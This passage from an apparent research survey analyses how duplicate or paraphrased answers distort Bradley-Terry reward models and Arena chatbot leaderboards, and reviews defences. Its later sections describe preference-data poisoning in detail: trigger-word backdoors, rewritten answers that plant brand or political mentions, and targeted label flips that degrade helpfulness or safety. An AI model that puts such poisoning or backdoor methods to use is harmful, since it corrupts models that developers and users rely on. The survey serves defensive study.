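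Xu and colleagues found that accuracy in a test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 70% with two answers but below 50% with four. They also found that two less common training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can favour longer messages. Both methods score a message by the language model's probability of writing it. A long message can be worded in many more ways than a short one, so if every wording gets the same score, long messages get most of the total probability.

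Pairwise data from this population don't have the problem. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time however many As are in the set, and they split evenly between two As. One set of Bradley-Terry scores describes all of these choices exactly, so adding copies of A leaves its lead at 0.41. This population is an exception, because differences in taste generally make pairwise data sensitive to padding. Procaccia and colleagues needed three types of annotator, with preferences that formed a cycle, for their counterexample. They describe the results of Xu and colleagues as mainly about three-way choices and populations with two opposed groups.

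### A model that allows for similar answers

Vote splitting distorts the scores because the formula can't represent two answers that appeal to the same people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study an alternative, the correlated probit model, which assumes that the values people place on the answers follow a joint normal distribution, so people who value one answer highly can also tend to value another highly.

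They prove that pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations, even with unlimited data. For example, if all answers are equally popular on average, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not the same people like both answers. Annotators' favourites among three answers are enough to recover the correlations. In the 60/40 example, B keeps its 40% when a second A is added, which suggests that the two As compete for the same supporters.

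When annotators pick their favourite of three answers, their choices can therefore make the usual formula give wrong results, but they also provide the evidence needed to correct it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues developed their method to fit individual tastes better, and report improvements on several real datasets. In its basic form, the method needs many choices among the same three answers. Datasets of freshly generated chatbot answers rarely contain such repeated choices, so a developer would first have to group similar answers.

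### Breaking choices and rankings into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices among several answers into pairs. This works only if the pairs include the right information.

A developer might record that the favourite beat each of the other answers. Among 100 annotators shown two As and one B, the 60 A supporters produce 60 wins for an A over B. The 40 B supporters produce 80 wins for B, because B beats both As. B leads by 80 to 60, and the fitted gap is again ln(4/3). Vote splitting remains because a record of favourites omits each A supporter's preference for the other A over B.

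When annotators rank all the answers, the 60 who prefer A place both copies of it above B, which gives A 120 wins. The 40 who prefer B place it above both copies of A, which gives B 80 wins. The ratio is again 60 to 40, so full rankings broken into all their pairs behave like ordinary pairwise data, and the gap rule applies to them.

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to rank up to nine answers at once because this produced comparisons faster than showing one pair at a time. The pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, so the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together.

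Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step fixed the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, because the reward model could process each of nine answers once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

This method offers little protection against padding. The training objective divides a prompt's total loss by its number of pairs, so extra answers don't give that prompt more weight than others. But each copy still adds comparisons with the prompt's other answers. The limit of nine answers per ranking probably does more to restrict a manipulator, since each copy takes one of the nine places.

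### Fitting a whole ranking at once

Developers can also fit a whole ranking without breaking it into pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Plackett-Luce model as the standard extension of Bradley-Terry for this purpose. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice follows the same formula as before, so the model also assumes IIA.

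Fitting only annotators' favourites penalizes copies, but fitting whole rankings this way rewards them. With two As and one B, and every annotator ordering the As at random, A's lead over B rises from ln 1.5 to ln 2, or about 0.69. This happens because each A supporter provides more evidence than each B supporter. An A supporter chooses an A over B twice, while a B supporter chooses B first and is left with a choice between the two As, which gives no information about B.

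The same calculation shows that a style can rank first even if only a minority of annotators prefer it. After one copy of A is added, A overtakes B if more than four-ninths of annotators, about 44%, prefer A. A manipulator promoting a style just short of majority support would therefore gain by adding a paraphrase of it, although the same paraphrase would hurt that style if annotators recorded only their favourite answers.

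This assumes that annotators must put near-identical answers in some order. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists ties among the problems with ranked data, along with inconsistent rankings by AI judges and cyclic preferences. Adding near-copies would make ties more common, so the size of the effect could depend on how a developer handles them.

### What recent pipelines record

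Most preference data still consist of pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and natural fit with probabilistic models of choice. But many pipelines build those pairs from a larger group of answers, and how they build them determines whether votes split.

For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared answers from two different models. They sometimes edited the preferred answer to improve it, which gave a ranking of three answers with the edited version first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that putting all the answers to a prompt in one training row made training more efficient without reducing accuracy. The edited version is nearly a copy of the preferred answer, but the editing doesn't consistently favour one style of answer over another. If 60% of annotators prefer style A to style B and everyone edits their favourite, A-style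 answers still win 60% of the comparisons with B-style answers.

Meta also discarded pairs with similar responses. If this removes only direct comparisons between a copy and its original, it does not undo the padding, because the copy's comparisons with other answers remain in the data. The removed comparisons had no effect on the scores, since the Bradley-Terry model already predicts an even split between equally scored answers.

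The Allen Institute for AI used four answers per prompt for its Tülu 3 models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects, such as helpfulness and honesty. The institute then paired the answer that had the highest average rating with a randomly chosen lower-rated one (*Tulu 3*, 2024).

In the example with two As and one B, this method can preserve the vote splitting. If the two As get slightly different ratings, a winning A is paired with the other A half the time, so only 30 of A's 60 wins are recorded as wins over B. All 40 of B's wins are recorded as wins over an A, so B leads by 40 to 30. If the two As get the same average, B is the only lower-rated answer when A wins, and the ratio returns to 60 to 40. Near-copies may often tie, because four whole-number ratings can produce only 17 different averages. The example also works only if GPT-4o's preference between the styles varies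 from prompt to prompt, since one AI judge replaces the two groups of people.

The institute changed its approach for *Olmo 3* (2025). For the version trained to reason at length, it took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one. Nobody chooses among several answers, so there are no votes to split. For another version, it added answers rated by an AI judge and used the lowest-rated one as the rejected answer. Pairing the best answer with the worst avoids vote splitting in the two-style example because each supporter's worst answer is always in the other style, so the ratio stays at 60 to 40 with any number of copies.

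Other recent projects use more of the available comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. Its method, similar to InstructGPT's, converts each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into pairs. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project to make AI agents handle private information appropriately, compares answers during the language model's training. It scores every pair in a group of sampled answers on a scale from −2 to +2, then rewards each answer by its average margin over the others. The reward depends on which answers the model produces, so near-copies among them can shift the ranking much as they shift average win rates, even if the original preference data contain no duplicates.

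The table shows how adding one copy of the target changes the result under each format. The numbers are for the 60/40 example with A as the target, where A leads by 0.41 without the copy.

| Data used to fit the scores | Effect of an equally good copy | A's lead with one copy | Effect of a visibly weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | Helps against a rival only if the target beats it head-to-head | 0.41 | Helps if annotators reliably prefer the original |
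| Favourite among three or more | Hurts, because the votes split | −0.29 | Little or none |
| Full ranking broken into all pairs | Same as choices between two | 0.41 | Same as choices between two |
| Full ranking fitted as a whole | Helps in the two-style example | 0.69 | Helps in the two-style example |

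## Duplicated models on public chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots with the same formula that reward models use to score answers. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to these votes, so its models correspond to the answers in preference data and its voters to the annotators.

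This makes Arena the closest public test of padding. A model there typically has thousands of votes, so the theory's assumption of plentiful data is more realistic than it is for freshly generated answers. The assumption that every pair is compared equally often is less realistic, because Arena deliberately shows the strongest models more often, which has much the same effect as adding copies of them.

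Model producers have good reasons to want a high rank. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

Small changes in score can also move a model many places in the ranking. Arena reports its scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives the overall ranking for the first week of September 2026. The top two models had 1507 (±5) and 1505 (±4) points. The model in 20th place had 1482, so the leader would beat it only about 54% of the time. Ten more points would have put the 20th-place model roughly level with tenth place.

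### Two identical entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tested what happens when someone enters the same model twice. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena leaderboard without disclosing that they were the same. Aya-Vision-8B is a small model from Cohere, an AI company where several of the researchers worked. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

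Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the two ranges overlapped. LMArena called the difference expected statistical noise in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A quick calculation supports this: if the margins are at the usual 95% confidence level, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

A producer could still exploit this noise. One copy ranked five positions above the other, even though the votes were no evidence that it was better. With margins this wide, entering a model twice and advertising the better score raises the advertised score by about 6 points on average.

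Singh and colleagues focused mainly on private testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased models on Arena and publishes only the best. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that this figure depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain fades as new votes come in after release.

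For identical variants, the company's figure is plausible. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so a developer who picks the best one also gets some genuine improvement. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Luck alone is less likely to explain that 38-point gap.

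The company also promised to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing, until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This helps because the votes that led the developer to choose a model then have less effect on its published score. It does not address copies that all stay on the public leaderboard, because their scores still include the lucky votes.

### Copies of one's own model

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyze the copying of models on public leaderboards. They assume that all voters share one set of Bradley-Terry scores and that each pair of models gets the same number of votes. Under these assumptions, copies could not change the order of the other models if votes were unlimited, just as copied answers could not change the order of other answers in unlimited preference data. Any benefit from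 copying must therefore come from the randomness of a limited number of votes.

They also assume that producers care about having the top model on some leaderboard, whether the overall ranking or a narrower one, such as models with openly available weights or models below a certain price. A producer's weaker entries then don't hurt its reputation, and only its highest-ranked copy matters.

Under these assumptions, adding a copy has two effects. The first, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect, always helps the producer, because the copy receives its own random votes and so gives the producer another chance at a lucky score. The second is the new-competitor effect. Every existing model is also compared with the copy, which shifts all the scores a little and can help or hurt the producer.

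The main technical step in the paper shows that the new-competitor effect is small. With $m$ models and $s$ votes per pair, adding one model changes any existing model's chance of scoring above all the other existing models by at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $C_m$ depends only on the number of models. Both terms shrink when there are many models and enough votes for each pair, while the benefit of an extra lottery ticket remains as long as the race is open.

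The theorem follows from this comparison. Suppose a model has a real chance of coming first on leaderboards its producer cares about, but there is also a real chance that none of the producer's models will. Then, with enough models and enough votes per pair, entering another copy raises the producer's expected payoff. Because the result must stay uncertain even with many votes, the theorem applies to models whose true qualities differ by less than the remaining noise. A copy of a clearly inferior model has no more chance of winning than the original.

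The paper's simplest example has $n$ producers, each with one equally good model. If one producer enters its model $k$ times, its chance of having the top entry is

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

If ten producers have equally good models and nine of them enter one each, the tenth wins 10% of the time with one entry, 25% with three identical entries, and 53% with ten. Adding more copies would bring its chance of winning as close to 100% as it liked. Copies help less against a better model, because random error in their scores has to make up the difference in quality, and the highest of several random scores rises slowly as copies are added. On average, the better score of two identical entries is about 0.56 standard errors above the true score, and the best of six is about 1.27 above. For the leader in September 2026, one extra copy would have raised its expected best score by about 1.4 points, roughly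 half its lead over third place.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true qualities. They added one to five copies of a model, simulated votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, and recorded the best rank among the copies. They repeated this for every model on several of Arena's leaderboards.

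Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Each additional copy helped slightly less than the one before. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where each pair had more votes.

The models that gained most had many others close in score, so a small lucky increase moved them past several competitors. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing because scores are more spread out there. A model that never falls below third place can also gain at most two places.

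These simulations use artificial votes and, unlike Arena, give every pair of models the same number of votes. But the simulated voters all agree about which models are better, which is the most favourable case for Arena. Real voters with different tastes would add another way for copies to change the ranking.

### Making producers choose in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each producer also submits a ranking of its own models. Arena fits the scores as usual and then lowers some of them. No model may score higher than another model that its producer ranked above it. In symbols, if $\hat R_j$ is the fitted score of model $j$, the corrected score is

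$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_i : i = j \text{ or the producer ranked } i \text{ above } j\}$$

The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B show why the rule removes the benefit of luck. Suppose Singh and colleagues had ranked copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 had scored 1069 and copy 2 had scored 1052, both scores would stand, and the best would be 1069. If the scores had been reversed, the rule would lower copy 2's score to 1052, and the best would be 1052. Either way, the producer's best result is copy 1's score, just as if it had entered the model once. The producer can still enter a second copy, but it must choose which copy's score will count before seeing the results.

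Arena would not have to identify the copies, which is useful because a producer can disguise a copy with minor changes and Arena may be unable to inspect the internals of a commercial model. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a producer can gain only a negligible amount by entering copies rather than entering each model once. In their simulations, the average gain from copying was about zero, although the new-competitor effect still moved some mid-ranked models up by as many as two places.

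The correction can also improve accuracy. If producers rank their models correctly, it never increases the largest error in any score. In the simulations, the resulting leaderboards were closer to the true order, often with dozens fewer pairs of models in the wrong order. This advantage disappeared only when the producers' rankings contained about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models.

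However, a producer may have a reason to give a false ranking. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight model, and only the open-weight one could win a leaderboard. An honest ranking would cap the open-weight model's score whenever the closed model scored low by chance, so the producer would rather rank the open-weight model first. Applying the correction separately on each leaderboard solves this. Another variant ignores the producer's ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two models, so that false rankings cannot override strong evidence.

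Copies entered one after another are a harder problem. A producer could enter a copy, see how it scores, enter another and rank it above the first, and continue until one scores well by chance. Since new models join Arena all the time, a working version would need some rule against this. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Copies of someone else's model

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't prevent a producer from padding the leaderboard with copies of a third model instead of its target. The producer could rank all the copies below the target, which would leave the target's score uncorrected, while votes on the copies would still shift all the models' scores.

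In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far adding copies of another model could raise a target model's rank, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target, they tried copying each of the other models in turn, up to ten times, refitted the scores, and kept the choice that raised the target's rank most. By the gap rule, the best model to copy should be one that the target beats more often than the target's closest rivals do.

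Choosing the best model to copy lifted one target by 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most targets gained between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. Finding these choices for all 55 targets took less than five minutes on one processor. A manipulator would need access to the vote data, but Arena publishes samples of it.

These gains probably overstate what real copies would achieve. The researchers gave each copy the original's recorded results instead of collecting new votes. In a Bradley-Terry fit, ten such copies have the same effect as counting every vote on the original eleven times. The dataset averages only about 67 votes per pair of models, so a recorded win rate is typically off by around 6 percentage points. Searching through 54 models for the best one to copy will tend to find one against which the target's recorded win rate is too high by chance. Real copies would get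 new votes, so the part of the gain due to chance would disappear.

Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of the dataset between a quarter and twice its original size. If the gains came only from luck, they should shrink as votes accumulate, but they grew slightly when the number of copies was held fixed. Only the smaller versions are informative here, because those larger than the original reuse the same votes and so repeat any luck in them. The results from the smaller versions suggest at least some of the effect comes from real differences in which models beat which.

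In general, the number of manipulated votes an attack needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as this dataset. Its size is a serious obstacle for someone who has to cast false votes, a form of false labelling that the researchers also tested. It is less of an obstacle for someone who enters copies of a model, because Arena's visitors supply the votes.

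The number of copies needed is a bigger obstacle. The live leaderboard has about 300 models, so matching the share held by ten copies among 55 models would take about 55 copies. Arena would probably notice so many similar models, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest refusing large batches of them. For ethical reasons, they did not attack the live leaderboard.

A model is easier to move up the leaderboard when it has many competitors just above it, as in the simulations by Hays and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues tested eleven predictors of the gain. The strongest was the number of models up to 50 points ahead of the target, followed by the gap to the model one place higher. They used data from only 55 models, so the exact strengths of the predictors are not very reliable, but both results are what one would expect.

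### Families of similar models already on the leaderboard

A leaderboard can contain redundant entries without any manipulation, since companies often enter several versions of one model. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether this already affects rankings by removing one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and refitting the scores. They then compared the order of the remaining models with and without the family's votes, which should be the same if irrelevant competitors don't affect the ranking.

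The most influential family raised or lowered a given model's rank by one to four places. Some models benefited from the presence of others in their own family. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher relative to non-Claude models when the other Claude models were present.

Removing a family of models also removes votes, which can itself change the ranking. The researchers therefore compared each removal with deleting the same number of votes at random. The loss of votes explained some of the change, but the boosts from the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families were larger than any that random deletion produced.

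They also removed single models. For 38% of models, adding or removing one competitor had a larger effect than any of five random deletions of votes. Even if a competitor's votes were no different from randomly chosen ones, removing them would produce the largest of the six changes about one time in six, ties aside, and trying many competitors makes it more likely that at least one would. The result is suggestive, but a test with hundreds of random deletions would be far more convincing.

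Claude models had the most influence, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 14,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved six other models up by one to three places. Its frequent comparisons had the same effect as padding the data with redundant answers, although no one had added copies.

### Giving less weight to low-ranked models

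As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues adapted a voting rule from Nauru. Under Nauru's version of the Borda count, a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on. Places near the bottom of a ballot differ little in points, so adding weak candidates achieves less. Researchers who studied Nauru's elections found that nominating extra candidates seemed much less effective there than in Kiribati.

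Arena's voters never rank all the models, so the researchers had to approximate this rule. They first ranked the models by their head-to-head results, then weighted the wins of the model at rank $r$ by

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

before fitting the Bradley-Terry scores. In this formula $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the harmonic weights apply, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ used in language-model training. At $\beta = 0$, the method is the ordinary fit.

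| Strength $\beta$ | Largest gain from copying (places) | Average gain (places) | Pairs of models the weighting reverses (of 1,485) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | None |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | About 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | About 110 |

The last column shows how much the weighting changes the ordinary ranking when nobody has added copies. The change is given as a number of pairs, converted from Kendall's tau, the paper's measure of agreement between rankings.

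Fleisig and colleagues prefer $\beta = 0.75$, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so this setting limits only the largest jumps. The full harmonic weights make the average gain much larger, possibly because the weights depend on the ranking, which copies can change. A copy that ranks above a rival pushes the rival down a place and reduces the weight of the rival's wins.

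At $\beta = 0.5$, the average and largest gains are both lower than in the ordinary fit, so this setting may be the better choice. It also changes the ranking less, reversing about 19 pairs of models instead of 40. However, the differences in average gain are small, and the researchers compared these settings on the same votes they used to measure the attack, so the best setting could be different on another leaderboard.

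### What carries over to reward models

Nobody appears to have tried these attacks on a reward model, so judging how far the results carry over is partly inference. An attacker should gain much less from luck but keep most of the gain from copying a third answer.

Luck helps on a leaderboard because each entry has its own score, which is how two identical models ended up 17 points apart. A reward model computes its score from the text, so identical answers always get the same score and an exact copy adds no extra chance of a lucky one. Any labels on the copy make the shared score more accurate. Paraphrases should behave similarly as long as the reward model treats them alike, which the work of Halpern and colleagues suggests it will if its parameters tie the scores of different answers together.

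Real reward models treat paraphrases less consistently than this suggests. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword prompts and pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, then checked whether reward models still scored the better answer higher. For a reward model with standard training, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, by 7 on difficult chat, and by 12 on safety questions. In one example, a leading reward model reversed its preference after only a few words were changed.

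The automatic rewording sometimes changed the meaning, so part of the drop may be justified. The experiment tested reward models that were already trained on new text, and did not add paraphrases to the preference data to see which answers benefited. But it shows that the scores of paraphrases can vary enough to change their order, so some of the benefit of luck may remain.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced the drop in accuracy caused by rewording from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety. The drop hardly changed on difficult chat and grew slightly on reasoning. The method also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by between 2 and 6 points.

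Luck can also matter later, when the language model trains against the reward model. Just as a producer on Arena benefits from its highest-scoring copy, a language model in training moves towards the highest-scoring wordings of an answer. Suppose the scores of an answer's wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a training strength of 10, under the formula for the ideal end point of training, that answer is about 1.65 times as likely overall as an equally good answer whose wordings all score the same. This advantage comes from inconsistent scoring and requires no copies in the preference data. Adding labelled paraphrases would probably reduce it, because the reward model would have more evidence that the wordings are equally good.

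Copying a third answer instead changes how much each opponent counts in the averages, and giving similar texts similar scores doesn't undo that. The closest test is the Paris experiment by Procaccia and colleagues, in which adding restaurant descriptions made a small neural network rank art above romance. The added descriptions resembled neither art nor romance, just as the copies in the tests by Fleisig and colleagues were not copies of the target. Each one also got a newly generated label, so the result does not depend on repeating old labels. But the experiment's design favoured the effect, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

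The leaderboard results are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in preference data, because Arena combines votes on all kinds of prompts. A model may be strong in one language and weak in another, and Fleisig and colleagues found that adding only Hungarian prompts could lift one model from 33rd place to 18th. Models can therefore beat each other in inconsistent patterns even if all voters have the same tastes. Answers to a single prompt lack this source of inconsistency, so copying a third answer works only if annotators really disagree. Copying may well produce smaller gains in preference data than on Arena.

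A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could train reward models on preference data with and without paraphrases of a third answer, collecting new labels for every added comparison. Real annotators would supply the labels in one version, and simulated annotators who all share the same Bradley-Terry scores would supply them in the other. Repeating each version with new labels would show how much of any change in the ranking came from chance and how much from differences in annotators' tastes.

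## Poisoning with false labels compared with padding

Most research on tampering with preference data concerns false labels, not redundant answers. False labels require changing far fewer comparisons than padding adds. In the three-answer example, reversing five labels has the same effect as adding about a hundred honest comparisons. False labels can also do things that padding can't, such as promoting an answer that every annotator dislikes, or making a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. However, they require someone to lie or alter the records.

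### Early attacks

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that preceded its own. In RankPoison, an attacker reverses selected labels so that the reward model favours long answers, and the language model trained with it then writes longer ones. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They added a trigger word to some prompts and paired it with harmful answers. The trained model was then more likely to give harmful answers when a prompt contained that word.

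Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model to mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative light whatever the user asked. They used no trigger. They had a language model rewrite answers that people had preferred to mention the subject, then added comparisons involving the rewritten answers to two public datasets. They added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which takes its labels from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs to a set of 44,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic.

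A reward model trained on the unpoisoned HH-RLHF data scored rewritten answers above the originals 22% of the time. After poisoning, it did so 88% of the time. On SHP, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a routine test of the reward model would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers trained a language model against each poisoned reward model. 18 of 24 attacks succeeded, meaning that unprompted mentions of the planted subject kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. For positive mentions on HH-RLHF, each of the six subjects appeared in at least 95% of answers. However, the researchers had also put the rewritten answers into the examples that first taught the language model to respond, so it already produced some mentions before the reward model influenced it. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the answers,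 it picked few with the planted subject until most of the candidates contained it. A developer can therefore limit this attack by getting the preference data and the initial training examples from different sources.

### PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built *PoisonBench*, a standard test for comparing models, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They assume that a developer gets preference data from outside and can't trace how each record was produced. The attacker can alter a small share of the records and use a commercial language model to help, but can't control the training.

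One of the benchmark's two attack goals is content injection, in which the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. For 3% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini slightly revise the preferred answer to include the subject, and kept the revised answer as the preferred one.

In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants to make the model less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 3,098 pairs, 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They chose pairs whose answers had similar overall scores but very different scores on the targeted quality. In the helpfulness version, the newly preferred answer scored about 1.9 points lower on a five-point helpfulness scale but only 0.2 points lower on overall quality, which is scored out of 20. Someone checking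 the data for obviously bad preferred answers would probably overlook such pairs.

Both attacks used a trigger, a short question at the end of the prompt. Fu and colleagues trained 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO, and tested them with and without the trigger.

Content injection had very uneven results. After training on clean data, Qwen-1.5-14b never mentioned Starbucks in 8,552 test answers. After poisoning, it mentioned Starbucks in 8,340 when the trigger was present. For Yi-1.5-9b, mentions of the four subjects rose by less than one percentage point on average. Label swaps worked more consistently. They lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, from clean scores mostly between 41 and 65, and honesty by at most 12 points. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally under both attacks.

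rDPO, one of the training methods tested, is a version of DPO designed to cope with randomly flipped labels. On Llama-2-7b, it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points, probably because the swapped labels are not random. They make up a small share of the dataset, but every label is wrong among the prompts that contain the trigger, so a correction for a low overall error rate misses them.

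Filtering looked more promising. Training only on the 10% of pairs with the best scores for instruction-following reduced Llama-3-8b's loss of helpfulness from 48 points to 8. But Fu and colleagues do not report testing a random 10%, so part of the improvement could come from training on fewer poisoned pairs, even if the filter were no good at finding them.

### More poison and larger models

For content injection, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the subject's frequency $f$ grew roughly in line with it. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, the fitted relation is

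$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

With no poison, this gives a frequency of 0.06%, which matches the clean model's five mentions in 8,552 answers. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2.

Under the researchers' formula, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise mentions of Tesla from 0.06% to only 0.07%. This suggests that very small amounts of poisoned data have little effect, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. The growth becomes dangerous when a few percent of the data is poisoned, because each further increase then multiplies a rate of mentions that is no longer tiny.

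The formulas are also rough. For Trump and the same model, the fit predicts an impossible frequency of 189% when 3% of the data are poisoned. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts 6.5%, but the frequency measured in the main experiment was 65%.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. In the Qwen-2.5 family, content injection raised mentions by an average of 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the largest. In the Llama-2 family, the average increase was 67 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Fu and colleagues call this pattern mixed. Their results for label swaps were more consistent, with a larger loss in the largest model than in the smallest in all six families they tested at more than one size.

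Part of the difference arises because larger models start with higher scores, which can fall further. The smallest Qwen-2.5 model lost 78% of its helpfulness score and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 82%. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) cites a study in which a model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. These results give developers no reason to rely on model size for protection.

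### How many labels an attacker must change

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) offers a theory of label flipping. Earlier experiments, including some by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of *reWordBench*), had measured the effects of false labels but explained little about when such attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues study a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In that setting, flipping a given label pushes training in the same direction by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose pushes add up to the required change.

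Because each push has a maximum size, there is a minimum number of flips:

$$\text{flips needed} \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\tau}$$

$\lVert g \rVert$ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's goal, and $\tau$ is a DPO setting that scales the implied scores. If the dataset grows but its make-up stays the same, the pull and the minimum number of flips grow with it. Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which no set of flips of a given size can succeed, for example when the available flips push the model only weakly and in very different directions. Their experiments use at most 401 real preference pairs and start from targets that the researchers knew a few flips could reach, so they test the method for finding the flips more than the danger to a full-sized model.

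A similar rule applies to an attacker who can only add records. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this case for both RLHF and DPO and, according to Yang and colleagues, shows that the number of false records must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Other researchers, however, have found that the absolute number of malicious examples matters, not their share of the data.

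These findings may apply to different attacks. To change how a model ranks answers to ordinary prompts, an attacker needs enough false labels to outweigh the honest ones about the same answers, so the share of false labels matters. A backdoor relies on a trigger that never appears in honest data, so no honest labels counteract it, and a fixed number of examples may be enough. The three-answer example is an attack on ordinary prompts. With 10,000 comparisons per pair instead of 100, the attacker would have to flip about 450 labels instead of five.

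The effect of false labels depends on which labels are false as well as how many. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), researchers used the internal workings of reward models to find the pairs that contributed most to how the models scored safety. They then flipped a small share of those pairs' labels and trained new reward models on the result. Safety scores dropped substantially, but scores for ordinary chat hardly changed, so a developer who tested only chat quality would not notice the drop in safety.

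### Who can insert false labels

An annotator can lie only about the pairs they are given. Suppose one annotator labeled eight of the 100 comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in the three-answer example. An honest annotator would prefer $a$ in about five of the eight, so this annotator could supply all five false labels without help. If 40 annotators shared the work equally, as the team behind InstructGPT might have done, each would see only two or three of these comparisons, and three or four people would have to cooperate.

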